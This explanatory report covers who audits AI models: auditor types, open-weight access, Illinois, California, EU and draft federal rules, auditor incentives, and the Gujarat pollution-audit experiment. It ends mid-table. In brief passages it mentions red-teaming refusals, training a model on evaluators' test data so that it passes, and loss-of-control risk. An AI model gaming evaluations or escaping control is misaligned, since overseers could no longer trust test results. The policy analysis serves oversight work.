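# Who should audit AI models, and what open-weight models change

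## What an AI model audit is and who can carry one out

An AI model audit is a systematic check of an AI model, or its developer's safety practices, against stated claims or standards. Auditors may work for the developer, an outside firm or a government, or they may have had no previous dealings with the developer. For most of the industry's history, AI companies have largely judged their own technology. In September 2026, six of them (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes an outside check on their safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is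 also no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko's September 2026 article in Scientific American, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### Audits, tests and certificates

Definitions of an AI audit vary in strictness. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit in general as a qualified party examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. For the most capable models, they also require deep and secure access to information the company does not publish. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which an auditor must at least be able to send a model inputs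 and observe its outputs, and the need for further access depends on the question. The broader definition suits somebody who is choosing an auditor, because the strict one excludes researchers without a contract by definition.

Under either definition, an audit needs something to check against, which distinguishes it from the tests it uses. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of requests to write malicious software. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, would measure how often the model refuses the requests in that set. In a red-team exercise, people would try to get around the refusals with disguised or unusual requests. An auditor would probably use both, then ask how the developer arrived at 99%, whether the test requests resembled those of real attackers, and whether the version tested is the version on sale.

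Each kind of test has known weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues note that benchmark questions may have leaked into a model's training data, and that a benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. Red-teaming results depend on the team's skill, so a team that finds nothing may have lacked the skill to find problems.

An audit can produce a certificate, a statement that a model or company met some standard on some date. Developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that certificates lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on no longer hold. A buyer should therefore first check which version a certificate covers.

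Audits also differ in what they examine. Auditing a model, a product built on it, and the company's risk management are separate jobs. A model might pass every test while its developer stores it so carelessly that someone could steal it, and a company can create risks with a model it uses only internally.

### Weights, and what "open" means

How much an auditor can examine depends heavily on who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, the necessary software and enough hardware can run the model.

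Running a large model can require expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes and needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips to run. Those chips cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers. At the original two bytes per weight, the model needs twice the memory, and the chips cost at least $300,000. Smaller models can run on a personal computer.

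Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify it. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model through the developer's service or by special agreement. An auditor who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can keep the same version for as long as they like, while the developer of a closed model can update it halfway through a test. The developer's service may also filter content, so an auditor who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or the filter. An auditor with the weights can also inspect the model's internal computations, or train it further to see whether its safeguards survive.

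An open-weight model is not necessarily an open-source one. In the fullest sense, open source means the developer has also published the training data and training code, which would let an auditor investigate where a behaviour came from. Solaiman and colleagues observe that "open source" has never had a settled meaning in AI and that people often misuse the term. When a vendor calls a model open source, the practical response is to ask which of the weights, data and code it has released. None of these contains the company's incident reports or safety meeting minutes, so releasing them helps with auditing the model but much less with auditing the developer.

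### The five kinds of auditor

Five groups of people can carry out an audit. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, and individual cases vary.

| Auditor | What they typically see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The weights, training records and internal reports, as far as management allows | The developer |
| Contracted auditors: outside firms or organisations with an agreement | What the agreement allows, often little more than a customer sees | Often the developer; some work unpaid or on grants |
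| Independent verification organisations (IVOs): outside bodies recognised under law | What the law or licence entitles them to | Depends on the law; it may still be the developer |
| Government bodies | What the developer agrees to supply, or the weights if these are public | Taxpayers |
| Uncontracted auditors: researchers, journalists, civil-society groups | What any member of the public can reach | Their employers, grants or themselves |

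The developer's staff know the model best but have the least freedom to report unwelcome findings about it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. Diakopoulos says the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. He suggests calling the work an "evaluation" rather than an "audit" when a product team checks its own product.

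Contracted auditors are outside the developer's chain of command but still need its cooperation. They usually work under one-off confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Almost anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the White House accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, so two developers could both comply through audits of very different rigour. The complaint is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter entry rules.

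IVOs are an attempt to fix this through legal recognition. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, described them in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* as outside assessors who can certify models against specific claims or requirements. Legal recognition can require such a body to meet standards or risk losing its status, but it does not by itself stop the developer from choosing the body or paying its fees.

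Three government bodies come up repeatedly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government and is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In May 2026, according to the consultancy EY, it made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to access their models before release. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, and Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers dealt with before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models and has taken part in international testing.

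People disagree about whether governments should do most of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues think they should not, because most governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and because a single institution would then hold too much power over AI oversight. They favour private auditors under public supervision. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would do this auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, but the staffing problem they describe is real.

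Uncontracted auditors don't need an invitation from the developer, which can't use a contract to limit what they investigate. They normally get the same access to a closed model as any customer, and a developer that dislikes their work can cut them off or threaten legal action. If the model is open-weight, they can download the same weights as a government laboratory, though they may not be able to afford to run it.

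### The five choices in a safety judgement

An audit produces information that somebody else has to act on. The safety judgement, or the decision about whether a model is safe enough, consists of five choices: what is tested, who tests it, what evidence counts, what threshold the model must meet, and what happens as a result. A different party can make each choice, and most confusion about "independent" audits comes from assuming that if the tester is independent, the other four choices are too.

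An audit can be worthless if its scope is too narrow. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, and CDT cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even with excellent access to the model, an auditor may learn little if they have only three days of computing time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats test data and computing power as separate needs, because an auditor with more of both can test more extensively and be more confident in the findings.

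Joint international tests provide direct evidence that an institute can take part without being in charge. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied three joint exercises run by government AI institutes and recorded what each of the ten member institutes did. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and the published record shows no Kenyan institute running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is recorded as running tests that others had designed. The study relies on published documents, so it could miss work that nobody wrote down. Its distinction between deciding what to test and controlling the means to test it is still useful, because some participants did only one of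 the two.

An invented example shows how the five choices work in a commercial audit. A company called Larkfield is about to launch a closed model, Heron. It hires Pell, a competent and honest security firm, to find out whether Heron could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Pell gets two weeks with the model through Larkfield's ordinary service, using a version that Larkfield froze a month before launch. Under Larkfield's policy, a model may go on sale if it solves fewer than 40 of the 200 test tasks, or 20%. Heron solves 31, or 15.5%. Pell reports this accurately, and Larkfield's release committee reads the report. The company launches Heron on schedule and announces that outside experts have audited it.

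The announcement is true, but Larkfield decided what to test, and left out biological weapons and the model's effect on users in distress. It limited Pell to the older version of the model and to two weeks. It also set the threshold at 20%, and if it had chosen 15%, the same 31 solved tasks would have meant a failure. The contract didn't require Larkfield to delay the launch after a bad result. Only the testing itself was done by an outside firm, which Larkfield picked.

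Pell did nothing wrong, and replacing it with a more famous auditor would change very little. Desai warns of a similar problem in her own hypothetical case, where an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She says that even when an auditor finds a serious flaw, the developer decides whether to test further, fix the problem or restrict the release.

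Under other arrangements, for instance, a legislature could set the threshold, or a regulator could gain the power to block a release. Anyone arranging an audit, or deciding whether to rely on one, can ask who makes each of the five choices.

Two changes now under discussion would redistribute these choices. The first is to let more people audit. Auditors whom the developer didn't hire can choose their own subjects and methods, so at least those two choices would be spread more widely, but it is far from clear that the choices of threshold and consequence would be. The second is to have a government agency hold the model's weights. The agency could then run a test, or repeat it a year later, without the vendor's permission, and it could use the model for its own work as well as audit it. It would also take on work that the vendor would otherwise do, and it might have no say over how others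 use the same model.

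## Which auditors the current laws and agreements call for

Illinois is so far the only US state that requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement starts in January 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but doesn't require developers to use one, and Virginia has ordered a study. The EU's code of practice and the White House accord both call for outside checks, but they apply only to companies that choose to sign. A draft bill in Congress would go further than any of these. None of these measures, including the draft bill, would let an auditor block a release.

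### Where each one stands

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Open-weight developers of that size are not exempt. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with those of California and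 New York, which generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

Two California bills became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for outside assessment, though the law explicitly leaves developers free to ignore it. AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or carry out certain audits without registering.

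Virginia's HB 797 is more modest still, since it orders only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is feasible and what effects it would have. The topics listed for study include other states' practices and the cost to the state. The governor approved the act on 8 April 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours such audits, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

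The relevant European text is the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers do it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act, which have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The chapter covers only the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

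The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 created no legal duties. Mascellino describes four layers of control in the two-page accord: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. The accord set no deadlines, so the signatories agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan reports that each company is to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so a company could hire its auditor a month before it has written down what the auditor should check.

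The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June 2026. It has no bill number or legal force, and its sponsors would have to start again after the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The draft would require developers above the same $500 million threshold to hire IVOs licensed by CAISI, separately from CAISI's own testing of models before release. One section is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", so the bill might displace the Illinois audits. Illinois lets developers satisfy its law by following a federal one, provided the federal law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord requires nothing, so it seems unlikely to qualify.

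### The terms side by side

Virginia has no row in this table because its study hasn't produced any rules for auditors.

| Instrument | Who may audit | Who selects | Who pays | Access owed | What becomes public | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing automatic; the attorney general can seek fines for some violations |
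| California SB 813 | An IVO with a state designation | Whoever wants the audit | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | None specified | The state's criteria for IVOs | No set consequence for the developer |
| California AB 1405 | From 2029, a registered auditor | Whoever wants the audit | The assessed company may pay "reasonable compensation" | None specified | The auditor's registration details | The auditor suggests fixes to the company |
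| EU Code of Practice | A qualified, independent external evaluator | Developer | Not fixed; some access after release is free | Adequate access, information, time and resources | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Developer commits not to proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | The signatory company | No terms reported | No terms reported | No terms reported | A board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |
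| Great American AI Act (draft) | An IVO with a CAISI licence | Developer | Developer, by implication; CAISI writes the funding rules | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | The developer's safety framework, but not the audit report | IVO recommends fixes to the developer and reports to CAISI |

### What the auditor examines

An Illinois auditor checks a company's compliance with the law, mostly by checking a document the company wrote itself. Each large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological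 or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves the developer less choice over what to test. In the earlier example, Larkfield left biological weapons out of the audit of its model, Heron. If Larkfield were large enough for the Illinois law to apply, its framework would have to address them. The audit would probably still leave out Heron's effect on distressed users.

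An Illinois audit might also involve no testing of a model. The company's framework has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the annual auditor's job is to check compliance and internal controls. The auditor could do much of that by reading documents and interviewing staff, so a clean audit doesn't show a buyer that anyone doing the audit tried to make the model misbehave.

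The EU Code requires outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own evaluations. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a risk if the model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as another model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator; the Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

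The scope of California's law shrank as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 813*, covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law, and would have set up a new commission to run the scheme. The final law defines a covered audit only as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. IVOs must still show expertise in assessing risk, but the law doesn't list the risks they must examine.

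Press accounts differ on what auditors do under the White House accord. According to Mascellino, they assess whether a company's controls are working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes them as checking whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These could be quite different jobs, since a model might work as its designers intended and still help somebody build a weapon. Until the companies publish their instructions to the auditors, outsiders can't tell which job the auditors were hired to do.

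### Who counts as an auditor

Illinois has no licence or register for AI auditors. The third party must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. The developer hires the auditor, so in practice it will decide first whether a firm qualifies. The attorney general could presumably object later to a bad enough choice.

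California is setting up the missing system for designating auditors, but it won't be ready for the first Illinois audits. The criteria for IVOs are due the day the Illinois duty begins, and the register can follow a year later. A company that needs an auditor before 2028 therefore can't rely on a California designation and will have to check the firm's staff, methods and finances itself. SB 813's list of what the agency must consider is a reasonable place to start. It covers technical expertise, conflicts of interest, and freedom from the assessed company's control.

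Under California's SB 813, auditors can choose to seek an IVO designation, which is a mark of expertise. Registration under the state's AB 1405 will be compulsory but requires much less. An auditor must provide business details, describe its standards and procedures, and pay a fee. The law requires auditors to include their registration number in advertising, so buyers should keep in mind the notice the state must publish that registration is not an endorsement.

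AB 1405 requires auditors to register only if they assess an AI system on behalf of somebody else and are checking controls needed to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot for her own research, or a newspaper that investigates one, would not ordinarily need to register. Transparency Coalition describes the statute more broadly, as prohibiting any unregistered person from conducting an AI audit. If that were right, the law would shut out most uncontracted auditors.

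AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the enacted laws. Auditors may not assess a system that they materially helped to design or operate. They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and individual auditors may not seek or accept a job there during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this, so an auditor could join as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants and accounting firms can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead, which should make it easier for large accountancy firms to enter the field.

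The federal draft would make licences harder to get. CAISI would have to find that an applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its auditing plan was adequate. It would also have to revoke a licence if changes in the technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. In return, licensed IVOs would get broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity might attract firms that would otherwise find the work too risky, but it would also remove one reason for auditors to be careful.

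Even under the draft, the developer chooses which licensed IVO to hire. All the instruments let the developer choose its auditor, within whatever limits they set on the pool, and none routes the auditor's fee through a neutral body. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, but those fees go to a state agency, and the developer still pays the auditor directly. The main protection in both Illinois and California is a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result, which doesn't address the auditor's interest in being hired again the next year.

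### What the auditor sees, and who sees the report

The Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the law. The law doesn't mention the model's weights or a right to test the model, and a developer could argue that an auditor checking compliance needs neither. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

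The federal draft is clearer about access. Developers would have to give auditors prompt access to records, staff and systems as well as materials, and keep their security restrictions "narrowly tailored". The auditor would have to describe any material limit on access in the report. AB 1405 similarly requires a registered auditor to tell the client about significant gaps in the available evidence or access. Illinois requires the auditor to explain its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed. It does not explicitly require a list of what the company withheld, but whoever signs the contract can easily add that requirement.

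The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. Otherwise, a developer could use them to train its model to pass the test. Once a model is on sale, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

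Illinois requires the most disclosure of audit results. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. But the developer chooses the redactions, and the law entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only to the redacted report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore know little more about an audit than the public does.

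Under the federal draft, by contrast, the IVO would send its report straight to CAISI's director, who could demand the unredacted version and the supporting evidence. The public would have no right to any of it under the Freedom of Information Act. A government agency deciding whether to use a model would therefore learn more under the federal arrangement, provided CAISI shared what it knew, but a hospital or a school would learn more under the Illinois one.

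California's laws do not require anyone to publish an audit's findings. A registered auditor gives its report to the audited company, and an IVO reports to the state each year on its own methods, governance and funding. Under the EU Code, developers send the EU AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, along with their own account of the model. They publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

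### Whose threshold the model has to meet

Illinois lets the developer set the threshold at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous. The developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses that threshold, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own description. Suppose Larkfield writes its existing 20% limit on cyberattack tasks into the framework. Pell, the auditor, would have to report that Heron's score of 15.5% complied, even if Pell's own experts thought 10% was the highest safe score.

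Larkfield could also raise the limit to 30%. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and Pell would then audit against 30%. The publication requirement has some value because companies can no longer loosen their rules quietly. Announcing a strict limit and ignoring it also becomes riskier. But an Illinois audit can't establish that the limit was sensible.

Under the EU Code, signatories similarly define their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. For the White House accord, each company is writing its own minimum standards, which are due in January.

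Only the federal draft would take this choice from the developer. Its IVOs would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether the company had followed them. Under the draft's definition of adequate, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. There is no accepted way to make this comparison. One IVO might decide that faster drug discovery justified a one-in-a-million chance of helping to start an epidemic, and another might disagree, without either making a technical mistake. The test results used in the comparison are also doubtful, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns. CAISI could narrow the disagreement through its rules and its approval of each IVO's methods, but it would then be setting much of the threshold itself.

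### What follows a bad result

In Illinois, a critical audit report has no automatic consequences. The auditor describes any significant failures and recommends improvements, which the company may decline. However, a company violates the act if it fails to comply with its own framework, so the report could give the attorney general grounds to sue. No one else can sue under the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, with revenue just above $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

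The EU Code goes further on paper, because signatories commit not to release or continue with a model if they find its risk unacceptable. They still make that judgment themselves, with the outside evaluator's results as one input. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a signatory has more to lose than an Illinois developer if regulators conclude that it ignored its evaluators.

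California's penalties apply to auditors. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and can suspend or end an IVO's designation. SB 813 gives developers a mild incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

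Signatories of the White House accord answer to their own boards, whose independent committees are supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditors find. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The federal draft would put the most pressure on developers. Within 30 days of an audit, a developer would have to tell CAISI how it had responded or planned to respond to the recommendations, and attach the IVO's signed opinion on whether that was enough. An IVO would have to report within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and alert the attorney general if a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, keep records or file the post-audit report. The draft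 doesn't list refusing to carry out the IVO's recommendations among these failures, and it asks developers to describe the corrective actions they have taken, "if any".

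## Deciding who selects and pays the auditor

A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can drop it after an unwelcome report, so an auditor that tells the truth may lose next year's contract. The best evidence for a fix comes from pollution audits in India. False reports there fell by about 80% after factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and independent engineers began rechecking the results. AI doesn't yet have a neutral body that could appoint auditors this way, so anyone arranging an audit today has to rely on weaker protections.

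Anthropic's deal with the consultancy Accenture shows how an auditor can have several financial ties to the company it audits. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its models. A dispute over an evaluation could therefore put much more than the evaluation fee at risk. These ties don't show that Accenture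 will be lenient with Anthropic, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it were.

### When honest reporting pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and is tempted to leave it out of the report. If the auditor cares only about money, it will report honestly when

b × P > L

where b is the chance that somebody rechecks the audit, P is the penalty for a false report, and L is the future fees that an honest auditor loses. The left side is the expected cost of lying, assuming that a recheck always exposes a false report, and the right side is the cost of telling the truth.

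Suppose Pell, the invented auditor from earlier, charges the developer Larkfield $2 million a year. Larkfield has a 90% chance of rehiring Pell after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an adverse one. Reporting the problem therefore reduces Pell's expected fee for next year from $1.8 million to $1 million, so L is $0.8 million. With a 10% chance of a recheck, the penalty has to exceed $8 million, or four years' fees, for Pell to be better off financially by reporting the problem.

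The true figure could be much higher, because this counts only one year of lost fees. Suppose that once Larkfield has rehired Pell, the chance of renewal is 90% each year. A favourable report then brings Pell nine more years of fees on average, and an adverse one brings five. That puts L at $8 million and the necessary penalty at $80 million, which a small firm couldn't pay. Taking away the firm's licence might be a more realistic threat, since the firm would lose all its clients at once, but Illinois doesn't license AI auditors.

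The same pressure can bias an audit without anyone deciding to lie. An auditor who wants to keep a client may give it the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result, and a penalty won't deter an auditor who believes the report is accurate.

Instead of raising the penalty, a regulator could set L to zero by assigning auditors at random. If Pell is equally likely to audit Larkfield next year whatever Pell reports, an adverse report costs it no audit fees, and even a modest penalty gives it a reason to be honest. Pell could still lose other things, such as consulting work for Larkfield. It could also save money by skipping the tests and writing a plausible report, so somebody still has to check its work.

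### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this kind of reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator.

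The old system already had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

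The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

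Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for suspended particles, a major air pollutant, while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. This looks much more like auditors making up passing readings than factories carefully staying within the rules.

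Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance less often at factories the researchers had assigned them to than at factories that had hired them, so the drop didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

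Factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the factories' records of past violations.

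Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because factories cleaned up when an honest report was likely to get them penalized. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

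The researchers tested their changes as a package, so the experiment can't show what random assignment would achieve alone. They argue that each part depends on the others. Rechecks do little if auditors can still win clients through a reputation for being lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. If nobody checked, an auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money without doing more work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although that comparison wasn't randomised.

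Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, attributes the adoption partly to broad agreement among regulators, factories and auditors that the old system had failed. The rest of India may now follow. National rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment, but an auditor's listed duties also include audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company behind the project. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and don't make clear how often companies will still choose their own auditor.

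### What carries over to AI

In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to assign across hundreds of factories. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable models at specialist non-profits and government institutes. If only two firms can competently test for biological weapons risks, random assignment can only choose between those two.

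The draw would still help, because an auditor's chance of getting next year's contract would not depend on this year's report. But if a developer could get one of the two firms removed from the list, it would have nearly as much power as if it chose the auditor itself. In a small market, the rules for adding and removing firms therefore matter as much as the draw.

A small market could also have an advantage. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, though they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's business. That seems sensible for AI, since a new auditor each year would spend much of its contract learning how the developer's systems work.

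Rechecking an AI audit is harder than rechecking a pollution audit, where a second team can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment. Repeating a model test can require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. These are often difficult to obtain, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so two honest auditors may get different results.

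Fining an auditor $8 million for a discrepancy that might be chance would be unfair. A recheck could instead establish whether the auditor ran the tests it described and whether the results support its conclusion. That would catch invented data, as in Gujarat, but would often miss a generous judgement about a borderline result. Since the left side of the formula is hard to raise in AI, reducing L matters more there than it did for pollution.

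The effect on pollution is least likely to carry over to AI, because Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory, whereas an adverse audit in Illinois has no automatic consequence. Appointing auditors neutrally would probably make AI audits more truthful, but developers would have less reason than the factories did to change their behavior.

### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies would still let the developer choose the auditor but aim to limit the resulting harm, while others would have someone else choose or pay the auditor.

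| Remedy | Who selects | Who pays | What could still bias the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict disclosure | Developer | Developer | Fear of losing the contract |
| Revenue limits | Developer | Developer | The same fear, but with less of the firm's income at stake |
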